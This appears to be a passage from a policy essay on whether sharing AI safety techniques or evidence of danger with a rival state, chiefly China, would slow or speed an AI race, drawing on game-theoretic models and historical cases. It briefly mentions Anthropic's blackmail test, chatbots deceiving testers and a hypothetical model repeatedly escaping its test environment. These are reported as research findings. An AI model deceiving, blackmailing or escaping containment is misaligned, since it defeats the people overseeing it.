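Part of the disagreement with the first model may come from whether choices are gradual or all-or-nothing. A developer that can raise performance in small steps can give up a little safety and stop. If it must choose between releasing a model and not releasing it, a small improvement in safety can lead it to accept a large risk. AI involves both kinds of choice. A developer can change the length of a testing period by a week, but a government either gives an AI system a role in nuclear command or does not. Safety techniques that affect all-or-nothing decisions seem more likely to backfire.

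A technique can also save money. The "safety tax" is the extra cost of deploying an aligned system instead of an equally capable one that is not aligned. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who divide their computing power between safety and performance. In a simple version of their formulas,

s = A × √(computing power spent on safety) ÷ performance,

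where s is the odds against a disaster and A is the productivity of safety work. Performance grows with the square root of the computing power spent on it.

Suppose a rival uses 20 of its 100 units of computing power for safety and runs a 5 per cent risk of disaster. It then receives a technique that doubles A. If it keeps using 20 units for safety, the risk falls to about 2.6 per cent. But it could instead cut safety work to about 6 units, keep the risk at 5 per cent and gain about 8 per cent in performance. The world would then be no safer, and the leader, facing a faster rival, might reduce its own safety work in response. If the rival overestimated the technique, it could cut safety work even further and end up with a more dangerous system than it had before.

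The pace of safety research may matter as much as how much any one shared technique helps. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or pause development at any time while safety research advances steadily. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. A disaster is possible only while the most capable system is ahead of what safety research can handle. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, the firms pace themselves, and in between either outcome is possible. So a technique that only lowers the risk of being ahead of safety research makes racing more likely, much as in the Stafford model.

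Faster safety research has the opposite effect, because it shortens the pause needed for safety to catch up. If a firm is six months of full-speed development ahead of safety, and safety advances at half that speed, the pause has to last a year. At three-quarters of that speed, eight months is enough. Fudenberg and Koh also give a condition for two firms, level with each other and exactly level with safety, to earn more by pacing than by racing. The yearly risk of disaster has to be at least (1 − g) × (α − β), where g is the speed of safety research as a share of top development speed, and α − β is how fast both firms' profits grow when both race. If that growth is 10 per cent a year, the required risk is 5 per cent when g is one half and 2.5 per cent when g is three-quarters.

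This is some reason, though not a conclusive one, to prefer continuing cooperation on safety research to giving a rival a single finished technique. Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of safety research as fixed and do not model a one-off gift. In their model, racing can also remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as development.

### What experiments and accident records show

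No one has measured how a government responds to a safer AI system. The nearest evidence on racing comes from a laboratory game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one and gave a higher immediate payoff, but it also raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied. That chance could reach a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

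If players compensated for lower risk, those facing a maximum risk of 60 per cent should have chosen the unsafe option more often than those facing 90 per cent. The researchers found no significant difference. The most reliable predictor of a player's next move was the opponent's last one. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and also when they had fallen behind.

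The experiment therefore supports the idea that a leader will act recklessly if a rival does, but gives little support to the idea that lower risk makes players reckless to begin with. But the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both sides. The researchers also looked at opponents' moves only after their original hypotheses had failed, so those findings need a new test.

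There is much more evidence about road safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that American car safety standards for features such as seat belts had brought no overall benefit, because drivers had responded to the extra safety by driving more intensely. According to *Give PrEP a chance* (2019), a paper on whether the same worry applies to HIV prevention, later research proved his results wrong.

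Findings on helmets conflict. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, told participants that they were wearing an eye tracker, which was mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks in laboratory tasks where a helmet offered no protection. Injury records suggest otherwise. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a 2023 review, describes an analysis in which adjusting for supposed risk compensation barely changed the estimated protective effect. *Unhelmeted Riding, Drunk Riding, and Unlicensed Riding among Motorcyclists* (2023) found that riders without helmets in Taiwan were more likely to be drunk or unlicensed. This may only mean that careful people wear helmets, so it cannot show how wearing one affects a rider's behavior.

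Other people might also respond to the protection, as the leader does when its rival's systems become safer. A study by Walker suggested that drivers behave differently around cyclists in helmets, but *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing* (2013) re-examined his data and found that drivers were no more likely to pass close to a cyclist with a helmet. The evidence on other safety measures is also mixed, according to the literature review in the Israeli study *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023).

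On balance, people sometimes compensate, but seldom by enough to cancel the benefit. This gives a leader reason to doubt that compensation always defeats a safety technique. It is weaker evidence about states in a race, because a state that deploys more cautiously may lose the competition, whereas a cyclist loses nothing by riding more cautiously than others. Modeling Cooperation expects compensation to be stronger in AI for this reason, and also because a developer does not bear all the harm from a disaster and may face no regulator.

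### Locks for nuclear weapons

Governments have faced a similar choice before. A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from launching or detonating a nuclear weapon without a secret code. It addressed a real danger. Stafford and colleagues recount that President Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, in case he could not be reached, even though he knew that someone down the chain of command might do something foolish.

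The United States shared PAL technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of accidental or rogue launches. According to RAND, earlier contact between American and Soviet experts helped make this possible. The lack of such contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though other conditions tended to favour it.

American policymakers had a further objection to sharing locks with Pakistan. They feared that a government with firmer control over its weapons would keep them closer to ready for launch, and that the total risk might rise as a result. A lock makes an unauthorized launch less likely at any given level of readiness, but it does not stop a launch that is ordered by mistake, and weapons that are ready to fire leave less time to discover a false alarm.

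The two cases are compatible. A country that already keeps its weapons at high readiness has little room to respond to a new lock by taking more risk, just as a developer at the performance boundary has little room to do so in response to a safer model. A country that keeps its weapons at low readiness partly because it distrusts its own controls has much more room. But the evidence from the Pakistani case is only what American officials feared, and their prediction could not be tested because it led them to withhold the technology. The Soviet case shows that a state can decide to make its main enemy safer, but it doesn't by itself show how much safer anyone became.

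RAND applies the same reasoning to China. Sharing safety techniques ("seatbelts and brakes") could help Chinese organisations move faster with AI, because people are more willing to give important work to AI they can trust and control. China might then become a stronger competitor. It might also use slightly safer but still unreliable systems in military roles, where a mistake could start a crisis, or have a civilian accident whose effects spread beyond its borders. RAND thinks even talks on managing risk could have some of this effect.

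The risk depends largely on how China already uses the system. If Chinese companies already sell chatbots to everyone who wants one, sharing a technique that makes chatbots less likely to deceive their users carries little risk. The risk is greater if the technique makes an AI adviser somewhat more reliable in a military crisis and Chinese commanders have so far refused to use one. Before sharing it, the leader would want to know why they refused and whether that improvement would be enough to change their minds.

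## Caution: how shared evidence of danger could slow a rival

Evidence of AI's dangers matters when a rival is about to deploy a risky system because it thinks the system is safe. It matters less to a commander who already refuses to use an AI adviser because it makes mistakes, and who does not need to hear that AI is dangerous. The evidence does not change the system, so it can lower the risk only if someone acts on it.

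Shared evidence of danger can slow a rival only if five conditions hold. The rival must underestimate the danger, and it must not already have the evidence from published research or its own tests. The evidence must reach the people who decide how fast to go. Those people must be willing to slow down when they think the risk is higher. They must also fear a shared disaster more than losing the race, since slowing down may mean losing it.

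### What two states gain by learning the true risk

The technology race model by Stafford and colleagues can illustrate the harm a mistaken belief might do. In their model both states know the true risk, so the figures here come from an extension in which each state acts on the risk it believes exists. As in the earlier example, enmity is 0.3. Full deployment has a 22 per cent chance of causing a disaster (δ₀ = 0.22), but both states think the chance is 15 per cent.

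If both states believe the risk is 15 per cent, they deploy their best systems at once, because full deployment would be the only equilibrium at that risk. They expect the race to end in disaster 16 per cent of the time, but the real figure is 23.5 per cent. If both learn the true risk and settle on the safer equilibrium, they wait while the leader is ahead and deploy only limited versions if the rival catches up. The chance of disaster then falls to 3.7 per cent, although neither system is any safer.

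The two states may not settle on the safer equilibrium, even when both know the truth. In a more reckless equilibrium, the leader deploys a limited version while ahead and both states deploy fully once they are level, which brings the overall risk to about 10 per cent. Once level, a state that expects its rival to deploy fully has an expected payoff of −0.35 if it also deploys fully and −0.45 if it holds back, so it deploys fully. The evidence makes restraint possible, but each state must also expect the other to hold back.

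A leader deciding whether to share evidence already has it. Suppose the leader knows that the risk is 22 per cent, while the rival still believes it is 15 per cent and is ready to deploy fully. The leader would rather deploy its own best system first than leave the outcome to a rival that will take the risk anyway, so both deploy fully, as they did when neither knew the truth.

| Who knows that the risk is 22%, not 15% | Overall disaster risk, enmity 0.3 | Overall disaster risk, enmity 0.6 |
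|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Only the leader | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Both states | 3.7% or about 10% | 23.5% |

In the low-enmity column, the leader's knowledge is useless until the rival has it too, whereas a safety technique changes the risk as soon as the leader uses it. In the high-enmity column, the evidence makes no difference because both states would deploy fully even if they knew the truth.

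A warning could do some good even if the rival only partly believes it. If the rival raises its estimate from 15 to only 18 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which it waits while it is behind, and the overall risk is about 10 per cent. But raising the estimate to only 16 per cent would not help, because full deployment would still be the only equilibrium.

### What Chinese officials and engineers already know

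There is some evidence that China's government has taken the danger less seriously than Washington has. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese regarded American talk of misalignment and loss of control as rather abstract and thought it had little to do with how they saw AI spreading in China. Chinese companies have followed a state-approved strategy of building AI into manufacturing and other industries, while their American competitors have concentrated on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a model that can do any intellectual task a person can.

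Chinese officials may still be right about their own systems. A model that schedules deliveries for a factory is probably less dangerous than one that can break into a bank. If the American evidence comes from a much more capable model, Chinese officials could accept all of it and reasonably conclude that it doesn't yet apply to them. The evidence would be more useful if it showed how capable a model was when the danger began, since they could then tell how close their own models were.

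Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the US State Department under Biden, doubts that the Chinese are as ignorant of the risks, or as uninterested in AGI, as they claim. He says Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and many were impressed by Anthropic's Mythos model "to the point of despair". He and Sullivan may both be right if they are describing different people, since an engineer in a Beijing laboratory can know about a danger that a diplomat dismisses.

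Chinese engineers can also learn a good deal for themselves. They can run a published experiment such as Anthropic's blackmail test on their own models, and staff of Chinese AI companies contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on safety research. They would probably learn little from another example of a chatbot deceiving its testers. But they cannot test for a danger that appears only in models more capable than any they have, so they are most likely to learn something new from unpublished results on the leader's most advanced models.

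In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. Its memo said that distillation reproduces much of the original's performance at a fraction of the cost, and that the copiers deliberately remove the original's safeguards. The memo did not accuse Beijing of endorsing the practice. If it is accurate, some Chinese developers may have many of an American model's abilities without the test results that led the American developer to add safeguards. Those results would be useful to them, but an American official might not want to help a company he believes has copied an American product.

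Even good evidence may not reach the people who decide how fast a rival develops AI. When Xi Jinping met American leaders in Woodside, California, in 2023, he and his foreign minister appeared serious about setting up an emergency channel for AI. But the delegation China sent to the resulting talks the following year showed little interest in the dangers the Americans wanted to discuss. The leaders' apparent interest had not carried over to their negotiators, and what engineers know may likewise not reach the leaders.

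### Whether people who see more danger slow down

Developers sometimes slow down when they find a danger, as Anthropic did when it held back Mythos. But Anthropic had seen the results in its own laboratory, and its decision not to release the model did not mean that it stopped developing more capable ones.

Fudenberg and Koh give conditions under which perceived risk should be enough to slow a race. In their model of two firms, pacing (going no faster than safety research allows) becomes possible once the yearly risk of disaster reaches the cut-off given earlier, (1 − g) × (α − β). There is also a higher one:

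upper cut-off = (1 − g) × α

At top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Above the upper cut-off, both firms always racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium.

Suppose safety advances at half the top speed of development, α is 20 per cent a year and β is 10 per cent. The cut-offs are then 5 and 10 per cent a year. Two firms that put the yearly risk at 3 per cent will race. If new evidence persuades both that it is 7 per cent, they can pace themselves, but each will still race if it expects the other to. At 12 per cent, a firm that is ahead would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never slowed.

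In the middle range, a firm can lose little by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leading firm that slows down while its rival races earns about 1.5 per cent less than it would by racing too. That loss is still enough to make it race, and a firm cannot get the benefits of pacing just by slowing down first.

Evidence that arrives early could slow a firm that would ignore the same evidence two years later. In the equilibrium where firms pace themselves, a leader that is already far ahead of safety research keeps racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Pacing is also harder if each firm can hide its newest models until it deploys them, because the firms could then all end up racing no matter how high the risk is.

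Both firms in this model know the risk, so the model applies to states with changing beliefs only if those states act on whatever risk they perceive. The firms also lose only their future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the players also counted the harm to society. A government presumably cares about its citizens' lives as well as its companies' profits, so it might slow down at a lower perceived risk.

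### People who knew the risk and carried on

In a laboratory race run by Fernández Domingos and Han, higher risk only modestly changed how often players chose unsafe development. They analysed data from 338 people, recruited online, in 172 pairs. A player who had a setback lost all their earnings from the race. The screen showed players their current risk in every round, so they didn't need evidence from anyone else.

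| Highest possible risk of a setback | Share of choices that were unsafe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 90% | 56% |

Raising the maximum risk from 10 to 60 per cent reduced unsafe choices by about 8 percentage points. Raising it to 90 per cent had no further effect. This is surprising because, at 90 per cent, two players who always chose safely could expect 59 units of the game's currency each, while two who were always unsafe could expect about 7. More than half of the choices were still unsafe.

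Part of the reason may be that players were worried about each other. Among players who never change their approach, neither a safe pair nor an unsafe pair has reason to switch when the maximum risk is 60 or 90 per cent. Being the only safe player is the worst position, with an expected 5.4 units. When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, only the unsafe pair is stable. Raising the maximum risk from 10 to 60 per cent therefore made mutual safety stable, but raising it from 60 to 90 did not change which outcomes were stable. This is much like the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

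Players who had fallen behind were more reckless, which matters to a leading state deciding whether to share evidence, because the state that receives it is behind. But the finding is shaky. After rounds in which both players had chosen safely, the effect was statistically significant in one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113).

These online players stood to win only a few pounds and played for about ten rounds. They often ignored warnings, but that doesn't show that Chinese officials would ignore a serious one. Still, players tended to follow their opponent's last move, so a warning will probably work better if the rival also sees the leader behaving cautiously.

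Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how strong the desire to win would have to be for companies to race despite an enormous risk. His model covers three AI companies over the period from when AI can automate the engineering of new AI models to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent.

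The companies race even though they know all this. Each bears only part of the risk that its own speed creates. Most of the pressure to race comes from a valuable prize, which a company is more likely to win by going faster. When one company slows to the speed the common rule would set, its rivals also slow down, but not all the way to that speed.

However, Gan set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race, and he took the 75 per cent from an illustrative scenario. His result therefore shows only that real companies could behave this way without underestimating the danger, not that they would. If they did, more evidence would not help much.

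The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, continued despite fears that it could cause a catastrophe. Stafford and colleagues recount that a group of physicists met secretly in Berkeley in the summer of 1942 to discuss the bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, realised that a nuclear reaction might ignite the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the atmosphere and destroy all complex life. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but some worry remained when the physicists went ahead with the first test in July 1945.

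The Manhattan Project began partly out of fear that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first, yet it continued to its first test two months after Germany surrendered. A project that begins as a race can apparently continue after the competitor has gone. This would discourage a leader that hoped to stop a rival's programme with a warning, since by the time the warning arrives the programme may have thousands of staff and serve purposes other than winning the race.

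The physicists may not have ignored their evidence. By 1945 they had reason to think the chance of igniting the atmosphere was extremely small, and a person can worry about a remote possibility without thinking it should decide the matter. The case shows that a small perceived risk of an immense disaster may not stop a weapons programme. A government told that the chance of disaster was one in five might have acted differently.

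### When defeat looks worse than disaster

Everything so far depends on how badly the rival wants to avoid defeat. The extension of the Stafford model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. With the true risk at 22 per cent, learning the truth can cut the overall risk to 3.7 per cent only if enmity is below about 0.32. Between about 0.32 and 0.41, it can cut the risk only to about 10 per cent. Above 0.41 it does nothing, because the rival would gamble even while it was behind. In this example, then, the evidence can fail even if the rival thinks defeat is less than half as bad as a shared disaster.

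These numbers depend on the example, and nobody can measure enmity on such a scale. But the example suggests that a leader should worry about what its rival thinks defeat would mean. Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that there was almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a "winner-takes-all race". If Chinese officials come to see the race the same way, they will fear losing much more, and American test results will be less likely to persuade them to slow down.

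*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the harm from a catastrophe can be many times larger than the value of winning safely. Both states pause if they think the harm would be great enough, and both race if they think it would be small and the race is close. For a range of estimates, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause too.

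In their model, the leading state can also pause while its rival keeps racing, which is a less familiar outcome. The leader has a good chance of winning and does not want to lose it to a catastrophe, while the rival sees a brief opportunity to overtake. A leader alarmed by its own evidence could cause this by slowing down before convincing its rival. It therefore has a reason to share the evidence before slowing down, or at least to find out whether the rival believes it.

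Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, which would make a mutual pause more likely. They cite open letters, including one with over 30,000 signatures, and opinion polls, including one in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. These are good evidence that the subject alarms many people in the West, but they are little evidence of what the people who direct AI policy in Beijing think.

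*Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each company would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If companies can observe each other only imperfectly, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that another will stop first. Evidence of danger would then make every company want the race to end, but none would want to be the first to leave it.

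The leader can influence what its rival fears. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country which refrains from racing makes its opponents substantially less likely to race, because racing changes how they see their own interests. It also argues that there was not yet a true race in mid-2025, partly because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems. On this view, a leader that shared its evidence while developing AI as fast as it could would give its rival a reason to hurry as well as a reason to slow down.

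### Nuclear winter and the Soviet leadership

Research on nuclear winter in the 1980s is the closest historical case of evidence about a shared disaster reaching a rival. Knoblauch, in a review of historical work on the subject, summarises the hypothesis that fires after a nuclear war would fill the atmosphere with enough particles to block sunlight, cool the Earth and possibly end life on it. A country that destroyed its enemy without being hit itself might still starve. The theory was almost purely evidence of danger, since nobody could learn from it how to build a better or safer weapon.

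Soviet scientists read about the theory of nuclear winter in American journals. One of them, the climate modeller Vladimir Alexandrov, also studied it on American supercomputers, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A Scientific Thaw During the Cold War*. Scientists from the two countries kept visiting each other and exchanging climate research while their governments were openly hostile. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reports that the physicist Evgeny Velikhov and three Soviet colleagues testified about nuclear winter at a forum in the US Senate in December 1983.

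Convincing Velikhov turned out to be very useful, because he was already one of Mikhail Gorbachev's close advisers when Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* explains that the American scientists who had dealt with Velikhov in 1983 and 1984 had not known he was advising Gorbachev. It was largely by luck that they had a route to the next Soviet leader before he took office.

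It is much harder to show that the evidence changed Soviet policy. The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984* reproduces an American intelligence assessment that drew on foreign media and the debriefing of a Soviet scientist who had defected. The analysts thought they understood Soviet research on nuclear winter fairly well, and they knew what Soviet leaders said in public, but they did not know what those leaders privately believed.

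Some Americans suspected that Moscow was simply using the theory of nuclear winter against them. Goure (1985) wrote a report for the US Defense Nuclear Agency titled *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis*. A government can repeat a warning because it believes the warning or because the warning embarrasses its opponent, and its public statements may look the same either way.

Later evidence suggests that the concern was at least partly real. The physicist Frank von Hippel told the documentary producer Retro Report that Gorbachev had testified that nuclear winter made him more concerned about nuclear war and the arms race. In *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, Rubinson (2014) examined how the Soviet Union received the theory and concluded that it resonated on both sides of the Iron Curtain. In December 1987 Gorbachev and President Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated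 a class of nuclear weapons.

But von Hippel's account covers what worried Gorbachev and doesn't show that the worry led to a decision to build fewer missiles. Physics Today describes Gorbachev and his liberal advisers as already wanting to end the arms race, so nuclear winter may have been one more argument for what they meant to do anyway. The treaty also came more than two years after he took power, and many other things could have led to it.

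Slowing down was probably easier for the Soviet Union than it would be for a country in an AI race. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, so it could give some up and still deter an attack. A country that delays its best AI system may worry that its rival will use the time to get permanently ahead. So although the nuclear-winter case suggests that evidence of danger can reach a rival's leaders, it gives much weaker support to the idea that the evidence will make them slow down.

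### From Geneva to Mythos

American officials tried something similar with AI in 2024, when they met a Chinese delegation in Geneva. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans had arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegates dismissed their concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to American export controls, which they saw as a way of holding China back. The newspaper does not name the four, and the officials it does name are American, so the Chinese delegates might describe the meeting differently.

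If the account is right, the talks count against the caution argument, but they did not fully test it. The Americans were discussing a danger that was mostly in the future, and nothing in the account suggests they showed the Chinese unpublished test results or records of an actual incident. Distrust of American motives may also have mattered more than doubt about the danger. Sullivan said that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

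The two governments did agree in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Officials who think runaway AI is a theoretical problem can easily accept that a machine should not decide to launch a missile. The agreement also didn't require either side to slow its AI development, which presumably made it easier to reach.

Mythos changed the diplomatic mood much more than the Geneva talks had. By May 2026, about a month after Anthropic announced the model and shortly before President Trump's visit to China, American officials were discussing whether to revive talks on an emergency channel. Sullivan said the Trump administration had earlier shown little interest in continuing the dialogue, but that this changed within a few weeks. The September agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel followed.

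Part of the explanation is probably that a real danger succeeded where theoretical arguments had failed. But Mythos mainly demonstrated what an American model could do, and a Chinese official could be alarmed by that without being any more worried about misalignment. He might want an emergency channel because he feared American hackers. Washington also changed at least as much as Beijing, even though it had not received evidence from a rival.

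Willingness to talk also does not show that anyone has slowed down. On the American side, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several other AI companies soon supported him. But the White House accord that six companies signed at the end of that month contains no penalties, and Gan points out that it does not address how fast they develop AI.

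To tell whether evidence of danger had slowed a Chinese developer, one would have to look at what the company did, such as testing a model for longer, limiting who could use it, or putting off training the next one. Even then, the reason could be hard to establish. A company that released its next model six months late might have become more cautious or might have been waiting for chips. Leaders of China's top laboratories were complaining of a shortage of computing power before Mythos appeared, and some have said that they may never catch up with their American competitors.

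## How shared evidence of danger could speed a rival up

A Chinese official who learns that an American model can break into banks might decide that such models are too dangerous to build, or might equally decide that China needs one. Evidence of danger could make a rival hurry by showing that a weapon is within reach, revealing how far behind the rival is, suggesting that the side that is ahead is about to pause, or frightening the rival into building the same weapon for protection.

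### Showing that a weapon is possible

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an attention hazard as the risk created by drawing attention to especially potent ideas or data, even if people already know them. An enemy has many possible methods of doing harm, and anything that points to the best ones shortens the search. Bostrom calls it an idea hazard when a general idea is enough for a skilled developer to work out the details. Merely demonstrating that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to succeed at it.

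Anthropic's announcement of Mythos could have had both effects. Before April 2026, a Chinese laboratory might have had no strong reason to devote its computing power to hacking instead of, say, drug design. The announcement gave it good reason to think the effort would succeed.

Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices someone trying to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. In ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions, one commentator remarked that Anthropic would not let people use its strongest model but was telling them exactly how strong it was.

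An attention hazard is small if the rival already wants the ability or would acquire it anyway. Both seem at least partly true of China. According to Anthropic, some of Mythos's hacking skills came from general improvements rather than deliberate training, so a Chinese developer would probably get similar skills just by building better models. OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that, soon after the announcement, a Chinese firm claimed to be finding flaws with AI on nearly the same scale. If that is even roughly true, the firm had probably started before it heard of Mythos. The announcement could still have persuaded others to put more money into the work.

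### Learning the size of the gap

A capability result also helps a rival judge how far behind it is. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) ask whether such knowledge makes a race more dangerous. Their model has two states, each with a capability x drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each state chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is x − s, so choosing more safety lowers its performance.

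The winner deploys the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A successful winner receives 1 and the loser receives 1 − e, where e is enmity. Both receive 0 in a disaster. A state's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where "lead" is how far its performance exceeds the other's and m is decisiveness. If m is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning, so the race is mostly luck. The same lead gives it 65 per cent if m is 6 and 88 per cent if m is 20.

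The researchers compare three conditions. When capabilities are unknown, neither state knows its own or its rival's. When they are private, each knows only its own, and when they are public, each knows both. Learning a rival's capability can reduce the danger or increase it. If the states find that one is far ahead, the leader can be safe with little risk of losing the race, and the other has little to gain by cutting corners on safety. If they find that they are close, each may cut corners because a small advantage could decide the race.

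In this case, the leader has a capability of 1.2 and the better performer always wins (m is infinitely large). Enmity is 0.9 and μ is 1.44, as in the paper's main example. The formulas are then simple enough to work out by hand. The percentages below come from those formulas and do not appear in the paper.

| Capabilities are | Leader's safety | Disaster risk with a wide gap (rival at 0.2) | Disaster risk with a narrow gap (rival at 1.1) |
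|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | μ ÷ 2e | 20% | 20% |
| Private | x ÷ (1 + e) | 37% | 37% |
| Public | gap ÷ e, at most 1 | 0% | 89% |

When capabilities are private, the leader cannot tell whether its lead is wide or narrow, so it takes the same 37 per cent risk either way. When capabilities are public, a leader with a wide lead knows it can choose full safety and still win, but one with a narrow lead has to cut its safety from 0.63 to 0.11 to stay ahead. In this example, public information makes the race safer only if the rival is less than about 53 per cent as capable as the leader.

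The difference is smaller when luck matters more. With m at 6, the same example gives a risk under public information of about 10 per cent for the wide gap and 62 per cent for the narrow one. If the two states are equally capable and know it, each chooses a safety level of 2 ÷ (m × e), up to a maximum of 1, where m is decisiveness and e is enmity. With enmity at 0.9, the risk of disaster is 26 per cent if m is 3, 63 per cent if m is 6, and 89 per cent if m is 20. The risk is lower when m is low because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chances.

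Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, across all possible pairs of states, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness (m) is high. In their main example, private information is more dangerous when m is below 6, because a weak state that cannot see how far behind it is may take risks with safety. They expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures and researchers learn what works. If they are right, a leader can reveal its capabilities more safely early in a field's development than late in it.

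Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. They think credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race. But Khrushchev was lying, and states in the model cannot lie. The space race is a better example of a narrow gap that became public. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, whose own programme had been slow, launched a satellite less than four months later.

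The model does not cover a leader deciding whether to disclose a result, because its states cannot choose what to reveal. Their budgets are also fixed, so a state that learns it is behind cannot respond by spending more. An American disclosure would reveal only American capabilities, but the United States can already learn a good deal about Chinese ones because many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and test them. An American disclosure might therefore bring the two countries fairly close to the public condition.

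It is unclear how far China trails the United States in AI. In June 2026 the former White House AI adviser David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on important tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

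The answer also depends on the test. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports results for GLM-5.3, a model the Chinese company Z.AI released in August. In Anthropic's tests, it produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos. But the security firm Irregular found that it completed only three of 13 longer attacks at least once, while OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment. A Chinese official who saw the first comparison might think that a little more effort would close the gap. The second comparison might discourage him, or convince him that China needed to spend far more.

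### A pause as an opening

Evidence that alarms the leader may also lead a rival to expect the leader to slow down. If the United States is four months ahead and stops for six, a rival that carries on at the same speed ends up two months ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's similar argument that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them.

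Misalignment findings seem more likely than capability results to give a rival this opening. If a model is good at hacking, its developer can keep it from the public and go on building the next one. The developer has more reason to stop if the model keeps escaping from its test environment. Detailed records of the escapes would let a rival estimate how long the repairs might take.

But the rival can use the opening only if it is close behind, has the chips to keep going and is not frightened by the same evidence. Many followers also depend on the leader's work. One of the Chinese articles ChinaTalk translated argues that if American companies stop offering their best models to the public, trailing laboratories won't be able to distil them and will struggle even to learn how they work. A pause that keeps new models off the market could therefore slow the followers too.

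Bostrom argues that a country with a large lead may be safer if it slows down. Its secrets may leak faster as its lead grows, so inventing a new weapon may only bring forward the day when its enemies have it too. The argument applies less well to a country that is only a few months ahead.

Qian objects that American fears do not follow the measured gap between American and Chinese models. Tests have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet people keep describing China as catching up or even winning. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. American officials may therefore overestimate how much China could gain from a pause. It is also hard to point to a Chinese developer that has sped up because an American one stopped. A leader worried that a rival would speed up could share the evidence with an offer to slow down jointly,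 because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms may hold back if each expects the other to.

### Building the same ability for defence

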